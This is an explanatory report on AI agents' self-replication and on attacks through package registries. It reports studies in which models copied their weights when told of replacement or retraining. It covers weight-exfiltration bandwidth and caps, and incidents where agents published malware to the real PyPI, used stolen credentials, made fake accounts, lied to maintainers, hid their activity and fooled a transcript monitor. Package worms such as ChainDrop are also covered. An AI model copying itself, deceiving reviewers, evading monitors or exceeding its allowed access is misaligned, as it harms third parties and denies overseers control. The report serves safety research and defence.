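In all the experiments so far, people told the agents to spread. Researchers have also looked for models that copy themselves without instructions, and in some situations they have found them. Air and colleagues summarise three such studies:

- Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that engineers manage together, and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models attempted to replicate.
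- Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) told models that they were going to be replaced. Some of the most advanced ones sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server.
- Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials in this controlled setting, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

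The same model behaved very differently in the third study's comparison, apparently because the threat of harmful retraining gave it a reason to copy itself that it otherwise almost never had. This is worrying because a real model might come across similar information about its own future. This difference also makes the 80% figure a poor guide to how often Claude 3 Opus would have copied itself during normal work.

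The result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to interpret, because a competent engineer would often start more copies of an overloaded service. A model that does this may just be trying to keep the service running. Unauthorised copies could still cause serious trouble, but the model's behaviour would not be evidence that it wanted to survive.

Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a fairly specific reason, but there is little sign that they do so regardless of circumstances. Consistent with this, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. However, agents now work for long periods in company systems, and some will meet circumstances that no tester thought of.

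Evidence from 2026 has also made developers less confident about how models behave in general. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those disclosures, like OpenAI's July incident, mainly concerned agents that broke into systems they were not supposed to access.

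OpenAI's agents broke rules to get answers to a test, without any threat of replacement or retraining. Similarly, an agent could conceivably copy itself because a second copy would help it finish a task. Tests that tell a model it will soon be replaced would miss this motive. The Kubernetes study comes closer to testing for it, because the pressure in that study came from the work itself.

### How large the weights are

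An agent copying its own weights has to move a very large file. The file's size is roughly the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one.

Model weights are commonly stored at two bytes per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB and one with 122 billion takes up 244 GB. Storing each parameter less precisely, in one byte, halves these sizes to 27 GB and 122 GB. Air and colleagues report that the weights of Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 GB, so their version used about one byte per parameter.

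At one gigabit per second, or 125 MB per second, transferring 122 GB takes about 16 minutes, and transferring the 2 TB of a trillion-parameter model takes about four and a half hours. An agent that found an unguarded connection at night could finish either transfer before staff arrived in the morning.

If the company allowed only 1 MB per second to leave the machines that hold the weights, the smaller file would take about 34 hours to copy out and the larger one about 23 days. Security staff would have much longer to notice that something was wrong. Most work on those machines sends out far less data than this, so a strict cap needn't interfere with it.

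Anthropic described a cap of this kind in its May 2025 report on the safeguards for its ASL-3 security level. It had set preliminary limits on how much data could leave the environments where it kept model weights. It expected eventually to lower them until even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also required a second person to approve any employee's request for access to the weights, and suggested that it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

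A cap protects only the routes it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around its network controls by going through the package mirror. A mirror that can send data out at full speed would similarly undermine a cap on the main connection, even if the mirror was meant only for software downloads.

A low cap on the upload rate is also of limited use if an alarm goes unnoticed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents began getting through to the public internet on July 8, and the company detected the suspicious activity on July 19. The agents did not spend those 11 days exporting weights, but a steady upload of 1 MB per second would total about 950 GB in that time, which is nearly half the size of the trillion-parameter model above and several times the size of Qwen3.5-122B.

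The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop criminal groups, ordinary employees and many others, but not what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. An AI agent that helps with research on new models may have this kind of access. The same controls would still hinder it, but Anthropic did not claim they would be enough.

### What a copy needs in order to run

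A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The weights fit in the combined 160 GB at one byte per parameter, but would have needed 244 GB at two bytes. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one of these GPUs.

A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would need at least 25 such processors to hold its weights, and more memory to run. The processors would also have to be connected closely enough to operate as one machine. An agent might find a few suitable processors on a poorly secured server, but a free cluster of that size is much harder to find, and its owner would probably notice that someone was using it.

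Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory needed, usually at some loss of quality. The shortage of hardware limits how fast a large closed model could spread by itself, but a leak of its weights could still do harm because someone else could run the stolen copy later.

An agent could try to avoid the file transfer by teaching another model to behave like it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested a version of this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by training a new model on text the parent generated. The new model learned the replication instructions almost perfectly but picked up only part of the parent's knowledge. The process took days of computing and billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Hintze concludes that this is currently technically and economically infeasible for a large model.

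This makes copying the file the realistic option. Copying takes few resources and is exact, but Hintze argues that the file's size would make the secret spread of a current model easy to detect. Palisade's researchers are less confident, because companies that work with AI move such files all the time. A sudden 119 GB transfer should stand out at a dental practice, but it may look normal at an AI company, which is also more likely to have the graphics processors needed to run the model.

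### Open weights are already on the hub

An agent running on a publicly downloadable model does not need to smuggle out its weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), when developers let people download a model, more people gain access to it and can customise it and run it on their own machines, while the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor how it is used.

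Palisade's agents copied the original weights, which were already on Hugging Face, so uploading them there would only create a duplicate. An upload would add something if the agent or its owner had altered the model, for example by training it further, and wanted other copies to use the new version.

Most of Air and colleagues' agents did not use the hub, but some chose to download the weights from Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. Opus is a closed model, so the weights it downloaded were Qwen's, not its own.

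If the new machine downloads the weights from the hub, the first machine doesn't have to send out a huge file, and the connection may be faster. But the agent then depends on the new machine being able to reach Hugging Face. An organisation can block the site on servers that don't need to download models, or at least record each download. Neither step stops an agent from copying the weights directly from one machine to another.

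This makes the hub a convenience, probably a modest one, for an open-weight agent. It matters much more at the start, when it gives the first user a model capable of all this.

How capable that model is depends on how far public models lag behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year, and adds that it has narrowed considerably. After the July incident, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as its own agents. If so, people worried about self-copying agents have only a short time to learn from closed models before anyone can download similar ones.

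### Closed weights have to get out first

A closed model has much more to do because it must first reach its own weights, which are normally on different machines from the ones where its commands run. It then has to get them past the developer's access controls and limits on outgoing data. It needs somewhere to put them only after that, and a model hub is one possible place.

A model hub would be a rather poor place for an agent to hide its weights. The upload would need an account or a stolen token, which investigators could trace and the hub could cancel. Hugging Face's staff could also find and delete the files. A private repository would keep the weights out of public view, but they would still be on servers the company controls. An ordinary rented storage server has some of the same weaknesses, but its owner's business doesn't involve examining AI models.

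Size alone might not expose the upload, since large files are normal on Hugging Face. An unfamiliar model from an unfamiliar account could go unnoticed for a while, particularly if nobody had reason to look for it. The original developer would be more likely to recognise the model, but only if the developer knew its weights had been copied.

A public copy is harder to contain once people start downloading it. A leaked model from a leading AI company would attract a great deal of interest. Even if Hugging Face deleted its copy within minutes of a complaint, other people might already have the weights, which would make the closed model open-weight in practice.

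The most serious way a hub could contribute to an escape would therefore be by distributing the weights. Hubs thus have reason to act quickly on reports of stolen weights, and developers have reason to learn whom to contact before a theft happens. But neither measure would help much if the developer took 11 days to discover the theft. The best time by far to stop a closed model is before its weights leave the company.

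There appears to be no public case of an AI model uploading its own weights to a model hub. The closest known case occurred on May 26, 2026, about six weeks before the July intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents found six Hugging Face tokens that users had accidentally exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository. One agent then set up a small program on Hugging Face's Spaces service to relay web requests.

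This episode shows that agents could use other people's tokens to get write access to a hub and use it for something its owners had not intended. According to OpenAI, the agents put a web relay there that day. They had got access to an account, which is the easy part of putting a closed model on a hub. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the episode to the July intrusion.

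## Have AI agents put malicious code into public software?

On July 18, 2026, an AI agent running on Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, published malware on PyPI, and 15 real computer systems installed it. A week later, agents running on the same model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, but a human reviewer rejected it.

Both cases happened during hacking tests, so the testers had told the agents to hack something. They had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. But nobody had told the agents to attack real people or plant code in public software. In the replication experiments, by contrast, the researchers had told the agents to spread.

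### The package on PyPI

The first test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Irregular, which builds such tests for Anthropic, had invented a company for the agent to attack. The prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The test machines could actually reach the internet, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

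The agent soon found login details inside the exercise that gave it a way out. It also found a setup guide telling the invented company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. If the agent published a package under that name, the company's simulated computers should install it and run whatever it contained. Anthropic isn't sure whether the test's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. Publishing the package to a simulated registry would have been fair, but the agent published it to the real PyPI.

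Getting a PyPI account took the agent most of the session. In a later analysis, Anthropic numbered the agent's actions from 0 to 1,881. The agent had settled on its plan by about action 70 but did not publish anything until about action 1,400. It needed an email address to register, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It looked for a free number, tried to use login details for online payment companies and searched for cryptocurrency, but none of this worked. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted, opened an account and uploaded three versions of its package.

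Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security vendors, which automatically install new PyPI packages in isolated environments to check for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials when it ran the hidden code. The agent, which had not known the company existed, used them to get into the vendor's live database.

If Anthropic is right about the 15 systems, no ordinary programmer installed the package, so the case is a poor guide to how far a malicious version of a package people already use would spread.

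Anthropic has given different figures for how long the package stayed up. In July it said roughly an hour. On September 9 it said 90 minutes, and the next day it corrected this to less than an hour. The journalist Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public change log for *Edition 14* of a newsletter and found that PyPI had quarantined the project within 18 minutes of publication, which fits the corrected figure. According to Anthropic, PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. The agent had already collected credentials by then, so removing the package did not protect them.

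The agent was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed what it was doing. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had identified the PyPI run. It then told the affected organisations. At first it could reach only two, and neither had detected the intrusions.

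Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, of which only this one involved a package registry. It found no other incidents as serious.

### The attempt on an open-source project

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attack two simulated networks to compare the networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

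AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. Most of the 17 actions came from one agent following a single plan, so they are less independent than they look.

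That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. GitHub hosts the source code for many packages on PyPI and npm, so a change that a project accepts there can reach users in its next release. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then submitted malware disguised as an ordinary bug fix and created a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for the code.

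When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it, writing, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It replaced the hidden code with a different version and said publicly that it had fixed an accidental mistake. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

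The agents also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. They left instructions where other AI systems might find them. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

AISI discovered the activity on July 28, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had by then been going on for up to three days. AISI had been watching for unusual traffic in general and was not monitoring what the agents were doing. It found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone.

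Mythos 5 needed only an account to publish a package on PyPI, but to change an existing project it had to persuade a maintainer, and it failed. A successful change would probably have been more dangerous than an unknown package, because the project already had users. AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success. Another maintainer, short of time and reassured by the second account, might have accepted the code.

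### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models took everything they found to be part of the test because the prompt had told them that they had no internet access and should capture a flag. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so a convincing website does not prove that a test has reached real systems.

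The PyPI transcript already contained evidence against this reading. Early on, the agent wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It also wrote that uploading malware to the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, though they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them.

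By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing two faults in the models as well as the faulty setup. Its full assessment on September 9 called the two faults biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model carry on, and recklessness, which meant pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that what Claude had written did not justify the strong claims the company made in July about what Claude believed.

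Its researchers tested the first charge by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the session, the agent had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

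The researchers also paused the session at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real people or systems. Soon after the agent committed to the PyPI plan, as many as 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the agent published the package. Over the same period, the agent was trying to pay for phone numbers and find cryptocurrency, which hardly anyone would expect to do in a simulated exercise.

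In one of these interviews, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. In cases where it admitted some possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it reverted to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time.

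This doesn't prove that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no sign that it knew its reasoning was dishonest. The researchers also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. These sometimes showed signs of doubt where the written reasoning had none, but the researchers considered this weak evidence because the tools can produce false results. The behaviour would be dangerous either way, since a model that has convinced itself that its victims are fake can hurt them just as badly as one that is lying.

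### Would better evidence have stopped it?

To find out, Anthropic resampled the session. Its researchers went back to a particular point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times to see whether it behaved differently.

Researchers reran the episode, adding technical clues that the internet was real just before the point where the agent committed to uploading the package. The agent then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without the clues, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. In one rerun it wrote that the registry was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

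A single line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet had a much larger effect. With that line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated registry instead. Its beliefs about whether the server was real therefore seem to have affected its behavior somewhat. But it needed near certainty to stop, and websites outside of tests don't come labeled as real.

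Reminders about the rules also lost their effect quickly. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since. Without any reminder, it never stopped. An agent that works for thousands of steps may need repeated reminders of its limits, or controls that work without them.

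In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped after breaking into a real company's system during another test, once it recognised the company. When researchers later replayed that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. The original decision may have been luck, though a model with a small chance of stopping at each step could still stop eventually.

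Anthropic acknowledges that each rerun begins with a long record of the model behaving badly, so the model may simply continue the pattern. Other AI models did most of the grading, which makes comparisons between conditions more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Mythos 5 and its successors

A single transcript cannot show how common the behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulations and ran eight models through them from the start. One was a capture-the-flag task that the models could not solve within the rules. The models could publish malicious packages, attack outside companies or deceive code reviewers, all on a simulated internet. Other tasks involved ordinary programming and data work that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

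| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved notably badly in the hacking task. Anthropic describes it as the worst of its released models in all the simulations, but by these figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. The newest models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but in the hacking task Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than the older Opus 4.6.

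Anthropic warns against treating the percentages as real-world rates. Another AI simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often agents face impossible tasks with unclear limits in normal use.

Simulated tests of this behavior are also hard to interpret. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. A model that attacks only fake people might be harmless outside the test, but this isn't very reassuring, because in the July package case Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking a real registry.

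*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own simulations of the GitHub case. Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is more worrying than Anthropic's result, but the two are compatible, because Anthropic looked at what the models wrote while working, and a model may never raise the question of whether the harm is real unless someone asks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

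Anthropic published its own review of the UK transcripts on the same day, October 23. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) summarises the review as finding "severe overreach and dishonesty". Both organisations rated Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training. The other is that newer models are more aware of being tested, in which case some of the improvement might disappear outside the test.

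Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from several other companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in separate simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. As in the July tests, AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks.

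### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents seem to have been trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents had acted to solve the challenge. None of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents tried to copy its own weights. The PyPI agent used a malicious package to try to get into one invented company's computers.

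People worried about AI escaping might find this only partly reassuring, because a model whose only goal was to get a flag still opened accounts, searched for money and broke into a security company.

Anthropic also reported that in its own four incidents, its models had not tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. In the British incidents, however, Mythos 5 invented people, disguised its earlier activity and left help for other agents. The difference may be due to the obstacles the models faced. An agent can persuade a maintainer but not PyPI's sign-up page, so deception was useful only in the British incidents.

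The design of the tests explains some of the behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or attacks over the internet, because it had not thought this necessary. But some agents overstepped their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole cause.

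Anthropic traces part of the problem to a training decision. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, rewarding the model only if it accepted failure, and another version without those tasks. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and safety tests at the time showed only a small difference, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. A later version trained on more of them scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

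The company could not find a single root cause. It suspects that models also learn recklessness from flawed training tasks that reward cheating. To test a related idea, it deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on such tasks and put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models did.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the PyPI session. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Anthropic says that newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught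 the behaviour, and that the filters on its public models would have caught it too.

Both organisations have since changed how they run such tests. Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable and to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of just telling it that it has no internet access. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

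Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The known cases so far support that. But Mythos 5 also tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs on ordinary programming or data tasks. Those tests did not involve publishing malware, but they suggest that its attempts to cross boundaries were not limited to hacking exercises.

Most of the evidence about motive comes from Anthropic, which made the model, and AISI, which ran one of the tests. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. AISI also planned to have METR review its case. METR does not appear to have published its findings on either yet. Outsiders can check the PyPI case themselves because Anthropic has released the transcript, which is more than a thousand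 pages long.

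## How far can malicious packages spread on their own?

The package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI reached only the systems that installed it. A package worm can spread much further because it adds itself to other people's packages. In August 2026, one worm infected 444 npm packages in under four hours. People wrote it, and it did not need an AI model to spread.

### How a package worm spreads

A package worm turns one stolen account into many infected packages. Microsoft describes a cycle that is much the same in most of the outbreaks since 2025:

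1. A developer or an automated build system installs a package that contains the worm.
2. The worm searches that machine for login secrets, including tokens for publishing packages.
3. It uses those tokens to add itself to every package the victim is allowed to publish, and releases the results as routine updates.
4. Other people install the updates, and the worm starts again on their machines.

A package worm doesn't have to find a security flaw in each new computer, as a traditional worm does, because its victims install it themselves. But it can only spread further through people who publish packages. Someone who installs an infected package and has never published anything may lose passwords, but won't pass the worm on.

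Attackers can also use stolen secrets after the malicious package is removed. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker can save some of the tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. Victims can also reinfect themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia has handled cases in which a company both published infected packages and used them internally, so restoring a cleaned system could bring the worm back.

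### Nx: malware that used its victims' AI tools

The August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, used the same kind of theft but was not a worm. On August 21, Nx's developers accidentally introduced a flaw into their automated build process. A security researcher pointed it out publicly that evening, and the team tried to undo the change the next day, but the flawed version remained accessible. An attacker used it on August 24 to steal the project's npm publishing token, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

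Two days later, the attacker published malicious versions of eight Nx packages. A user reported the problem after about two hours, and npm removed the packages about two hours after that. In Nx's own account, *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner also says the packages were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five.

The malware collected cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens and other secrets, and posted them in public GitHub repositories. It also looked for AI coding tools installed on the victim's machine. Snyk, a security company, found that it tried to run Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q with their usual safeguards switched off, and to use them to search the victim's files. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way.

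Ordinary software can also search for secrets, as the AI tools did in the Nx attack. The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared a few weeks later, used TruffleHog, a free program made for that purpose. But the Nx attacker was able to use capable AI models through the victims' accounts, without supplying any.

The Nx malware did not spread by itself, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) noted. npm removed the malicious packages on August 26, but Safety reports that on August 28 attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

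### Shai-Hulud in 2025

The Shai-Hulud worm infected its first package at about 17:58 UTC on September 14, 2025, according to Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido. GitHub learned of the attack the same day, and another security company, Socket, disclosed it on September 15.

The worm took GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent them to the attacker and posted them publicly, so other criminals could use them. It briefly infected at least 25 packages belonging to the security company CrowdStrike.

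*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports more than 500 compromised packages. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. A worm can publish several versions of one package, so some of the larger totals may count versions rather than packages.

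GitHub deleted infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. GitHub says this stopped the worm from copying itself, and that without timely action it "could have enabled an endless stream of attacks". GitHub was describing its own work, but the outbreak did end. CISA told organisations to check their private package mirrors as well.

The second wave began on November 24, ten weeks after the first. It infected packages from Zapier, PostHog, Postman and other software companies, along with hundreds of supporting libraries, according to BeyondMachines. GitHub found that this version stole a wider range of secrets, was harder to detect and could destroy data. The attackers had evidently studied how defenders responded in September.

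The attackers may also have been in a hurry. npm had announced on November 15 that it would revoke an old type of token on December 9, and CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* suggests that they wanted to use those tokens before then. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### The outbreaks of 2026

Package worms became common in 2026. The figures below for February and March come from Hive Pro's *SANDWORM_MODE* and Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted the April and May outbreaks and the one at Red Hat. The others come from GitGuardian, Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, and Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

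| Date | Outbreak | npm packages infected |
|---|---|---|
| February 20 | SANDWORM_MODE, aimed at AI development tools | 19 look-alikes of real packages |
| March 20 | CanisterWorm | 47 at first count |
| April 29 | SAP developer packages | 4 |
| May 11 | TanStack and others | 169 by the end of the day |
| May 19 | AntV chart and graph libraries | 323 in about an hour |
| June 1 | Red Hat cloud packages | At least 32 |
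| Early June | IronWorm | 36 |
| August 4 | ChainDrop | 444 in under four hours |
| Early September | Reused Shai-Hulud code | 4 |

In all of these outbreaks for which researchers have described the theft, the worm targeted login credentials. The AntV version also tried to access password managers. Defenders stopped IronWorm before it reached any widely used package.

The May 11 outbreak began with TanStack, a family of tools for building web applications. The attackers got in by combining three weaknesses in the project's automated build process, without stealing a password, and then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

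An outside researcher noticed the worm within 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*. By then it had already stolen other publishers' tokens. By the end of the day it had infected four times as many packages as it started with, including those of the AI company Mistral. OpenAI disclosed that the worm also reached two employees' devices, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*.

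The next day, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. Unit 42 attributes the release to TeamPCP, the group it blames for several earlier waves. The code stayed on GitHub only briefly, but other people had it by then. The Red Hat outbreak in June used a worm derived from this code, and GitGuardian found that the derived worm kept spreading until June 5.

### ChainDrop hour by hour

ChainDrop began with keyv, a small data-storage library downloaded more than 150 million times a week. An attacker took over its maintainer's GitHub account and used the project's release process to publish an infected version at 09:35 UTC on August 4, 2026.

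Three minutes later the worm appeared in another publisher's package. The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing infected packages at 10:39. By then the worm had reached at least six other publishers. npm restored a safe version of keyv around 11:15, but researchers were still finding newly infected packages at 13:20.

The attackers had infected 11 packages through the maintainer's account, and the worm infected the other 433. The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* reports that the worm reached companies including Deliveroo and ServiceTitan within two hours. By 18:10 npm had reverted all 11 original packages, though infected versions of two of the later victims' packages were still available.

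Slow removal added to the problem of slow detection. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, says its monitoring flagged each malicious release within minutes. A registry has to be more careful, because deleting a harmless package can break other people's software. GitHub has a person confirm that a package is malicious before removing it, which is sensible for most malware but slow for a worm that can reach its next victim in three minutes.

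ChainDrop typically relied on install scripts, which npm had turned off by default the month before, so it would have had trouble starting on a machine with an up-to-date npm. Evidently many developers and build systems were still using older versions. Microsoft advised developers to update npm and set it to wait before installing newly released package versions.

The outbreak was probably smaller than the popularity of the infected packages suggests. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, puts their combined downloads at two billion a month. But keyv's infected version was available for only about 100 minutes. At the usual rate, people would have downloaded keyv about 1.5 million times in that period, and many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. Nobody has published a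 reliable count of the machines that ran the worm.

Attackers have since adapted to the new npm default. In *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026), Antipov reported for the Russian site SecurityLab that a worm infected npm and PyPI at the same time in late September. It ran when someone used the package's code normally, rather than during installation. In October, another worm spread through the company Tensorlake's official package. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, cites it and ChainDrop as evidence that such attacks have become ordinary.

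### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Like a population of AI copies, an outbreak grows only if each infected package leads to more than one other on average. This number depends on how fast the worm spreads and how long each package stays available:

new infections per package = infections per hour × hours before removal

Suppose a worm starts with 10 infected packages, and each one infects two more every hour. If the registry takes 90 minutes to remove a package, each infects three others before it is removed. The first 10 packages infect 30 more, which infect 90, which infect 270, for a total of 400 after three rounds.

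If the registry removes each package after 24 minutes, each package infects only 0.8 others on average. The first 10 packages infect 8 more, which infect about 6, then about 5, and the outbreak fades. The total never gets much beyond 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50.

Slowing the worm helps in the same way. If half of the machines that would have passed it on block install scripts, each infected package infects one other per hour instead of two. With removal after 90 minutes, each still infects 1.5 others on average, so the outbreak grows. Removal after 45 minutes lowers that average to 0.75, so the two defences together can stop a worm that neither would stop alone.

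Real outbreaks spread much less evenly. Three groups of packages, belonging to ServiceTitan and to two closely related sets of software tools, made up 293 of the 433 packages that ChainDrop infected on its own. One stolen token can add a hundred packages, while most installations add none. Even if the average is below one, a single installation at a large company can cause a big outbreak.

This also means the number of packages overstates how many separate victims the worm had. ChainDrop's 444 packages belonged to only a little over a dozen organisations, plus some independent publishers. Counting publishers would be a better way to predict further spread.

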